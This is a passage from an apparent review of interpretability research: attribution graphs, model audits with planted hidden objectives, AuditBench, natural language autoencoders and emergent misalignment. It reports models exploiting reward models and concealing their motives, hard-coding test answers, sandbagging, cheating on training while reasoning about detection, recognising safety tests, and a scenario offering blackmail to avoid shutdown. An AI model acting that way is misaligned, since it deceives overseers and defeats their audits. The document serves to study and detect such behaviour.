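In another case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where latents for the sound of "it" and for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The team had expected the model to choose a rhyming word only at the end of the line.

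Suppressing the "rabbit" latents at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The line changed before its last word because the same latents had helped to choose "like" earlier in the line. Replacing them with latents for "green" from another poem affected the last word only when the team made the edit at the line break.

The team also inserted latents for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time, though one line that the paper lists as a success ends in "hare". This is good evidence that latents active at the line break can determine a line's last word. It is weaker evidence about how often the model plans, since the team found latents for a planned word in only about half of the poems it studied. The model may not have planned a word in the other poems, or the transcoder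 may have lacked the right latents.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a total near 92. The other combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The latent for "6 plus 9" works like an entry in a table, and Ameisen and colleagues show why the circuit needs such an intermediate step. A latent adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. If f(x, y) is the total input for the sum x + y, with one contribution from each number, then

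f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A latent for "the sum is 5" should fire on both pairs on the left, so both values must be above the threshold. At least one value on the right must then be above it too, so the latent also fires for a sum of 4 or 6. A single step therefore can't produce a latent that fires for every sum of 5 and nothing else.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method people learn at school, but the graph shows a different one. Lindsey and colleagues recomputed the graph for the question in this conversation and found the same latents. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition from text written by people, while training separately shaped how it adds.

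The interventions support the account of two paths, though some are less informative than they look. When the team suppressed the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. This doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 plus 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence is that suppressing the final digits left the rough estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough estimate didn't affect the path for final digits. In the school method, by contrast, the tens depend on the result for the final digits. The answers didn't always fit the pattern, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91, where adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92.

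The same "6 plus 9" latent also fires outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, and adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. Replacing the latent with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Someone who had seen only the latent's effect on sums might have thought it was specific to them.

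Other researchers have described addition in terms of periodic patterns in the activations. Ameisen and colleagues consider their circuit largely compatible with this, but say their latents may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The graph may correctly separate the rough estimate from the final digit but divide each into units that the model doesn't use.

### What the graphs leave out

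Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The one-quarter figure is subjective, but it is useful to anyone considering the method because it includes the failures that case studies omit.

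Ameisen and colleagues use the error nodes to measure more formally what each graph is missing, and report two scores. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph's completeness score was 0.80 and its replacement score was 0.61, so the remaining 39% of the influence on the output started at error nodes.

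The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of two steps, only 64% (0.8 × 0.8) can be traced back through both. The cross-layer design helps because it shortens paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same example had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. On a prompt about capital cities, paths averaged 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

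Error nodes can dominate a graph when the input is unusual. The team traced the model's response to a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Smith and colleagues similarly found that SAE reconstructions lost more of the useful information on unfamiliar prompts.

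The graphs also don't explain why attention moved particular information, only what it moved. One prompt mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention picked that word because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

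Ameisen and colleagues call attention one of the most important directions for future work and outline how an extension could work. The score that decides whether one token attends to another depends on the activations of both:

score = xᵀ M y = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ M eⱼ)

Here x and y are the two activations and M holds the weights of the attention head. On the right-hand side, x is a sum of latents with values aᵢ and directions dᵢ, and y is a sum of latents with values bⱼ and directions eⱼ. Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one on each token. An investigator could explain the score by looking for the largest terms, but 100 latents on each token give 10,000 pairs. The explanation may also be spread over several attention heads.

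The graphs also omit inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for being unable to answer are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, an investigator may need to know why those latents were off. The team found them by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This worked because the researchers already had a suitable contrast in mind.

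Transcoders have some of the same faults as SAEs. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Some latents appeared to represent "say during", but no single latent was active on all twelve prompts. Grouping latents by hand can fix this for one prompt, but it makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Labels can be wrong too. Relying on ordinary text examples, the researchers at first thought a "6 plus 9" latent represented any sum ending in 5. They corrected the mistake by testing the latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every kind of harmful request, so a similar mistake about refusals would be much harder to catch.

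### Whether the model uses the same route

A graph with few gaps could still describe the wrong computation, because the replacement model may not reach its output by the same mechanism as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues call this match in mechanism "mechanistic faithfulness".

Training does not guarantee this, because a transcoder with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP's, as Ameisen and colleagues note. Suppose an MLP's output depends only on a quantity p, and another quantity q always equals p in the training text. A transcoder that uses q instead of p will have no reconstruction error, but its graph will trace the output to q. The mistake appears only when p and q differ, either on unusual text or because an investigator changes one of them.

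In one of their examples, a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, the cross-layer design changes the route shown in the graph. Separate transcoders for each layer show a long chain of "Copenhagen" latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with first-layer latents that write directly to later ones. This graph is easier to read, but it hides an interaction in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforce each other. If the original model relies on that interaction, the graph is unfaithful. The cross-layer design can therefore describe the mechanism less accurately, even though it shortens paths and raises replacement scores.

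The team tested how faithfully the local replacement model matched the original by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which leaves 36% of the squared effect unexplained (1 − 0.8²) even with the best possible rescaling. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstructed activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test.

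The graphs did better in a second check, in which the team ablated latents one at a time over 20 prompts and compared the effects on later latents with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which latents affect which others, but a poor guide to the exact effect of a change many layers later.

The interventions in the case studies are less strict than these tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and checked only the direction of the effect. In *Circuit Tracing* they also held attention patterns fixed, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. Under these conditions, if the graph has an edge from latent A to latent B, suppressing A will nearly always reduce B, because the edge was calculated from the same fixed weights. The real test is whether the change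 also reaches a third latent and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's output. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

### An edit through an unused pathway

Even a correct change in the output can mislead. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' three-coordinate example, a transplant changed the output through a normally dormant coordinate. The example comes from a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues about activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. Patching the first two coordinates separately would expose the mistake, because only patching a mixture of them changes the output. The output ignores the first coordinate, and the second is the same in both inputs.

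This objection applies in principle to the Dallas experiment, since the California latents add directions that could also contain dormant components. However, the latents were active on an ordinary prompt about Oakland, and the team had already traced their role in that prompt's answer. This weakens the objection somewhat, but much less for an edit at eight times the normal strength.

A second pathway can also hide the effect of suppressing a mechanism. If an investigator suppressed "Texas", for example, the shortcut from "Dallas" might still produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't require a mechanism to be necessary for it to count as part of an explanation.

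### Costs, tools and simpler methods

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute compared with training a probe. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B. An investigator needs to train it only once for each model and can then trace many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained user can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and understand the graph overall in one or two hours, though checking that understanding takes longer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the cross-layer design performs at least as well as separate transcoders for the same compute, but they expect useful graphs from separate transcoders too, or even from ordinary neurons.

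In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making such graphs on open models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the work to participants in the company's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research. The library calculates a graph from an existing transcoder and lets users test it by changing latents, and Neuronpedia hosts an interactive viewer. Outside researchers can therefore repeat the whole procedure on models whose weights are public, which they can't do with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

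Whether tracing is worth the effort depends partly on how hard the mechanism is to guess. A researcher could easily have guessed that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and looked for "Texas" with a linear probe. The rhyme example better shows what tracing adds, because the graph contradicted the team's first guess and showed where to look. Lindsey and colleagues argue that forming the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that simpler tools can test it afterwards. In the discussion of DeepMind's probing results, one participant praised the Anthropic papers for accepting manual adjustment and giving up the search for a "true basis", but thought it unclear whether the method produces better hypotheses than techniques that need no access to a model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues believe their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they had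 not registered their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

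## Anthropic's audits: a planted objective and real pre-release reviews

SAEs are most attractive when nobody knows what to look for, which is usually the case when a developer reviews a new model before release. The model may have a fault, but the developer has no labelled examples of it to train a linear probe on. Researchers imitate this situation with auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can tell whether a tool helped the investigators find the real fault or only a plausible one.

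Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known of these games in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three of the four teams found the planted objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of auditing tools.

### A model trained to exploit its graders

The model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with dozens of odd habits. Anthropic tested a newer method on the same game, and the announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), mentions putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, an investigator has to find the one motive behind all the habits.

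That motive was to exploit reward models. Developers often have people rate a language model's answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings, because it can score far more answers than people can. If the reward model has a bias, the language model can learn to give answers that score well even though people dislike them.

The team planted the motive partly by training the model on invented documents. It also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues later borrowed the document technique, and their instructions for writing the documents include an example that closely matches this game. The example describes a fictional Oxford study of more than 500 reward models from 20 companies, which finds that they give higher scores to behaviour people don't want, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes. In a fictional follow-up, reward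 models give very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, and higher scores to a plausible excuse. A language model that has learned to seek high scores from reward models therefore has a reason to hide why it behaves as it does.

Interpretability tools could help an investigator win, but Anthropic says they did so by letting the investigator trace the odd behaviour back to the training data that caused it. With an SAE, the investigator can find a latent that fires on a strange answer, then look for training documents on which the same latent fires.

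Semantic search does a similar job without looking inside the model. It ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, so an investigator who has noticed the chocolate can search for it and find documents about biased reward models. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's probing results, Marks cited the game as a task on which SAEs had seemed the best method until semantic search proved a good baseline.

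### What a strong baseline should change

Marks argued that people can draw two conclusions when a simple baseline does well on a task that had seemed to need an SAE. One is that the task was less impressive than it looked, so success on it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The other is that interpretability of any kind beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole field less important.

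The weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline. Semantic search uses nothing from inside the model, so for that baseline Marks put almost all the weight on the conclusion about interpretability in general. When linear probes, like SAEs, found spurious correlations, he thought this mostly moved credit from one interpretability method to another. But he doesn't count a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and ignore the direction it found.

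Marks was not very disappointed, because he had expected less of SAEs than many others. He was happy to call them a tool for "fancy clustering" that links the clusters loosely to the model's mechanisms. In his view, people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation have to revise their views the most. He also attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, which is the ability that auditing games test.

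His reasoning is fair for the auditing game, but semantic search works only if the investigator has the training data and the fault has left recognisable text in it. A real audit may lack either. Documents that discuss biased reward models at length are unusually clear evidence. Anthropic likewise says in its announcement that real faults may come from very rare data or from no particular data at all.

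Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. In July 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and it solved the game 13% of the time under conditions the researchers considered realistic. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so they ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Because the agent had several kinds of tool, neither figure measures how much SAEs contributed.

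### Secrets that a model will not state

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared individual tools on a simpler problem. They trained models to use information while denying that they had it. The "Taboo" models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word such as "gold" but never say it. Another set, also based on Gemma, answers questions as if the user were a woman, or a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. The last set, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

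A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret. To keep the task within its ability, the team told it what sort of secret to look for. The team also gave it one exchange with the secret-keeping model, plus whatever a given tool had found.

For the SAE tool, the team had to choose a few latents to show the auditor out of the many that were active. Simply taking the strongest would favour latents that fire on almost any text, so they used the score

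score = (average activation on the selected tokens) × log(1/d)

where d is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the latent fires. A latent with an average activation of 5 that fires on half of all tokens scores about 3.5, using natural logarithms. A latent with an average of only 2 that fires on one token in a hundred scores about 9.2, so the auditor sees that one first. The auditor received either the latents' labels or the tokens whose embeddings were most similar to their directions.

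On ordinary prompts, this information raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. So did the logit lens, an older method that converts an activation in a middle layer into a list of likely next tokens. When the team ran the same tools on the original models, before the secrets were added, the results gave no benefit or misled the auditor, except with the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode. This control shows that the tools had found something specific to the secret-keeping models. Tokens generally helped more than labels, which were broader and varied in quality.

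Methods that only use text did better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer so that the secret was the natural continuation. Another was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. Both methods exceeded 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens also beat the baseline in those two settings, but by less. Almost nothing worked on Taboo, although it helped to combine the text methods with a request for the word in another language.

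Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little in its activations for an SAE to find. Any tool that reads activations has this limit, however good its dictionary is, because the investigator has to record the activations while the model is using the relevant information.

An earlier draft of the study had reported more favourable results. The team had trained the Taboo and gender models only on data related to their secrets, which made the secrets unrealistically easy to find in the Taboo models' activations. They corrected this by mixing in at least ten times as much unrelated chat. Anyone who tests an SAE on a model with a planted fault could make the same mistake, since a fault planted through narrow training can leave a much stronger trace than one that develops in ordinary training.

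### AuditBench

Marks and Arthur Conmy, who helped supervise that study, also worked on AuditBench, which returns to open-ended investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They taught each behaviour through either documents that describe it or sample conversations that show it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations give 56 models.

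The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run it could chat with the target model, and in most it had one further tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it won if any of them was right. The team ran each tool 16 times on each model. These are the overall success rates that the paper states:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
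| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No additional tool | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues show the overall SAE rate only in a chart, but they state that SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The best tools that use activations were a form of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. No activation-based tool matched the top three in the table.

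The results depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. On models that had learned from documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five activation tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than plain chat. On the hardest models, which had this stronger training and had learned from sample conversations, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which of these cases is closest.

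SAEs did make a clear difference on one model, which had learned scepticism about AI regulation from documents. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The latents' labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the text-only tools in 15. SAE labels can lead an investigator to useful questions, but this result probably overstates how often they will, because the model was one of the twelve that the team had used to develop its tools, including the filter that selected which latents the agent saw.

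In another case, the agent failed even though the labels were good. The hidden behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE tool reported a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it affects other tools too. Some agents read Petri summaries that described a model's rising enthusiasm and mistook it for flattery.

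The SAE tool was also limited. It returned latents from 50 fixed, general prompts, and the agent could not request latents for its own prompts. It used a public SAE that Goodfire had trained for the original Llama model, not the altered ones. A person who could follow up a suspicious latent might do better, so AuditBench is stronger evidence against giving an agent a list of latents than against having experts use SAEs.

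Text-only methods aren't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which these methods were not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Black-box methods still did best in both comparisons that included SAEs, and they take fewer resources because they need no dictionary.

### Putting activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a different way to read activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, like a sparse autoencoder, compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but uses English text instead of a list of latents.

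A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes in an activation at the point where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces an activation. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(t)‖²

where h is the original activation, t is the verbaliser's text and R(t) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its words are separate choices that a small adjustment can't change gradually. It receives a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction.

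This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Suppose the verbaliser writes "ships" for every activation about kings and "kings" for every activation about ships. The reconstructor can learn to swap them back, and the loss will be as low as with correct descriptions. To keep the text meaningful, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries. The summaries alone let the reconstructor explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and full training raises this to 60% to 80%.

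NLAs can express concepts more directly than SAEs. If an SAE's dictionary has no latent for "reward models prefer this", the investigator must infer it from several others, whereas a verbaliser can write it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention the unpredictable gaps in what SAE latents cover, which absorption causes.

Anthropic reused the 2025 auditing game to test whether this advantage matters. This time the auditor, again an AI agent, had no access to the training data, so it could not win by searching for the invented documents. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden motive between 12% and 15% of the time with NLAs, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Anthropic trained the NLAs and SAEs for this test only on general data, which did not include the documents that planted the motive.

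This result is the most direct evidence that Anthropic has a better tool than SAEs for this kind of search. However, the success rate was low, the test used only one artificial model, and Anthropic calls the game a toy and interprets the result cautiously. The rate is similar to the 13% that Bricken, Wang and colleagues reported for a single agent, but their agent had tools for data analysis, so the two tests are not equivalent.

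### Invented details

NLA explanations can contain plainly false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the carrot-and-rabbit couplet again on Claude Opus 4.6, one explanation correctly indicated that the model was going to end its line with "rabbit", but also falsely stated that the model's input included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

To check that part, the researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When this difference was scaled up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines. The explanation was therefore partly a good guide to what the model would write and partly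 invented, with the same confident tone throughout.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the invented details usually fit the theme of the input. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore reads NLAs for themes rather than single statements, and tries to confirm what they suggest by other methods.

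A reader can check an invented quotation against the input, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction can't show whether such claims are true, because a text may contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. They contrast this with the Dallas experiment, which would have refuted the explanation if replacing "Texas" with "California" had not changed the answer.

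Evidence from a similar method supports the distinction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system by Chalnev, who arrived at nearly the same design independently. Its descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the 95.7% figure mainly as confirmation that the cycle of writing descriptions and rebuilding activations from them worked, rather than that the descriptions were good.

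Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can point to evaluations in which explanations became more informative as training progressed, for example about a user's occupation. Good reconstruction and true description therefore tend to go together, even though the loss doesn't guarantee it. Other researchers are trying to reduce the errors directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the task into two stages and trains with preferences between alternative outputs.

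SAEs have a similar problem, since their loss doesn't reward readable latents either, and a label can be wrong. But an SAE's latent is fixed, so an investigator can look at all the text on which it fires and correct the label, as Anthropic did with the "6 plus 9" latent. A verbaliser writes a new description each time, so investigators have to check each important claim separately.

### The reviews of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

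Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of both models. The most convincing finding concerned early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker, on very little evidence. In one prompt, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word "vodka" was not needed to trigger the switch.

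The team examined five conversations in which the model switched to a different language, and found that the explanations referred to that language well before the model wrote anything in it. This led them to check the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with answers still in the original language. The faulty data is evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. It shows that the explanations led the team to a real defect, though it doesn't prove every statement in them.

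In another case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a tool that returned a rigged result, and the model ignored the result and reported an answer it had worked out earlier. The NLA explanations suggested that it was relying on this stored answer. Šekrst and Geld note in their summary that attribution graphs supported the same account. Anthropic builds these graphs from sparse latents, so the latents helped to check a hypothesis that had come from the text explanations.

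In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a case of the model cheating on a training task. According to Anthropic, NLAs showed that the model was internally considering how to avoid detection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the finding more cautiously, as reasoning about grading that the model did not put into its output. This would be valuable to an auditor who could see only the final answer, but a reader can't check this kind of claim about internal reasoning against the input.

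### Signs that a model recognises a test

The NLA explanations suggest that Claude recognises safety tests more often than it says. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In one simulation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and it mentioned no suspicion that the scenario was a test, but the NLA explanations described a constructed scenario meant to manipulate it.

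Anthropic counted such explanations in other settings. They appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never expressed the suspicion openly. They appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

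Nobody can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure behaved as expected. It was higher in tests than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. It also changed as expected when they altered the model's internal activity in ways meant to make it more or less aware of being tested. They concluded that NLAs can detect awareness that the model doesn't express.

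The rewritten prompts are better evidence than the gap between tests and real use, because rewriting a prompt can keep the task the same. Programming benchmarks and ordinary conversations differ in many ways besides whether they are tests, so the figures of 26% and less than 1% are not directly comparable. But Šekrst and Geld object that all of these checks would also succeed if the model merely represented the prompt as artificial or recognised the format of a benchmark. The model could do either without having anything one would call a belief about being tested.

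The verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so if that model is good at spotting artificial scenarios, the verbaliser may be too. It could receive an activation that only describes the scenario, recognise it as a test, and add the suspicion itself. The experiments that change the model's internal activity make this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they don't show how much of the 16% or 26% comes from the verbaliser.

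If something inside the model reliably distinguishes tests from ordinary use, it could affect how the model behaves in safety tests, whether or not it amounts to a belief. The percentages don't show that it has this effect. To test for it, researchers need to compare the model's behaviour on the same task when the signal is stronger and when it is weaker.

### What has become of SAEs at Anthropic

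In audits, NLAs have taken over part of the work SAEs were meant to do, suggesting what might be wrong with a model. Anthropic says SAEs and attribution graphs taught it a great deal but produce complex results that trained researchers have to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present NLAs as a complement to existing techniques, not a successor.

NLAs need more compute than SAEs, which is one reason to keep both. Training an NLA requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the NLA then generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a long conversation, or to use one to monitor a model throughout its training. An SAE computes its latents in a single pass, so it can cover much more text. Each NLA also takes activations from only one layer.

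Anthropic has kept developing SAEs while adding a method that does better in its own auditing game, whereas Google DeepMind announced that it was giving SAE research less priority. The May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's series of informal reports, includes work that uses latents' connections to later parts of a model to predict which latents will steer it. In the June issue, Anthropic's fellows present SAEs trained on averages over whole turns of a conversation, and the report calls SAEs "a valuable tool". Anthropic asks readers to treat these reports like preliminary results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The reports show continuing interest in SAEs, but not that SAEs have succeeded in an audit.

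Outsiders can't repeat the audits of Claude because they lack the weights of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the NLAs trained on them, and the training data in which Anthropic found the faulty translations. They also lack the Claude 3.5 Haiku variant with the planted objective. For these audits, readers have to rely on the examples Anthropic chose and its account of how it checked them.

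The methods are easier to examine. Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try these NLAs on Neuronpedia. Cywiński's and Sheshadri's groups have published their models and code, so other researchers can rerun the comparisons with a better SAE tool or a more capable agent.

An outside group, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), tested NLAs on models with a known secret in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took the difference between the activations of a Taboo model and those of the original model, and had an NLA describe it. This recovered the secret word for most of the models. An NLA also worked on lightly modified versions of the model it was trained for, with a noticeable loss of accuracy only for the largest model they tried. An auditor could therefore reuse one NLA on several versions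 of a model, but would need activations from both the original and the altered model to make the comparison.

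## OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment

OpenAI also compared an altered model with the original, but did so to explain a fault that was already easy to see. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some in favour of enslaving humans. This behaviour, called emergent misalignment, is puzzling because nothing in the training data required general malice.

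In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

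Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. This kind of training gives the model only a score for each answer, which carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues concluded that general misbehaviour is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it before fine-tuning. Some of o3-mini's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

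### Ranking latents by change and by effect

To look for such a representation, the team trained a TopK SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, before its chat training. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on each token, and learned from 136 billion tokens of pre-training text at the model's middle layer. The team then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, an approach known as model diffing:

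1. They ran both models on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each latent's average activation had changed.
2. They ranked the latents by their average increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. Each latent's number is its rank.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that most increased misalignment.
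4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then studied the ten latents with the strongest effects.

The limit on incoherence matters because steering can damage the text. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports in a footnote that answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly when the steering was strong enough to cause misalignment.

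### The toxic persona latent

Latent 10 had only the tenth-largest increase but the strongest effect on misalignment. In pre-training text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen laughing about their raids. In chats it fires on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), most strongly on those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. It distinguishes these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The second figure better supports the label "toxic persona", because a latent that only detected rule-breaking would not separate one kind of jailbreak from another. Turning the latent up makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character.

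Turning this latent down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI reports that doing so almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction and affect different behaviours. The toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for satire increased factual errors. No single latent produced the same mixture of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model, so the toxic persona can't be the whole explanation.

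Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from pre-training text, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character and produces its other behaviour too. They tested part of this by steering the original model with latent 10 and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its prediction loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, so activating this latent would help the model fit incorrect advice during fine-tuning. This is better evidence about the cause than steering alone, which only shows what effects the direction can have. But other directions may reduce the loss too, and the team did not trace how fine-tuning activates this one.

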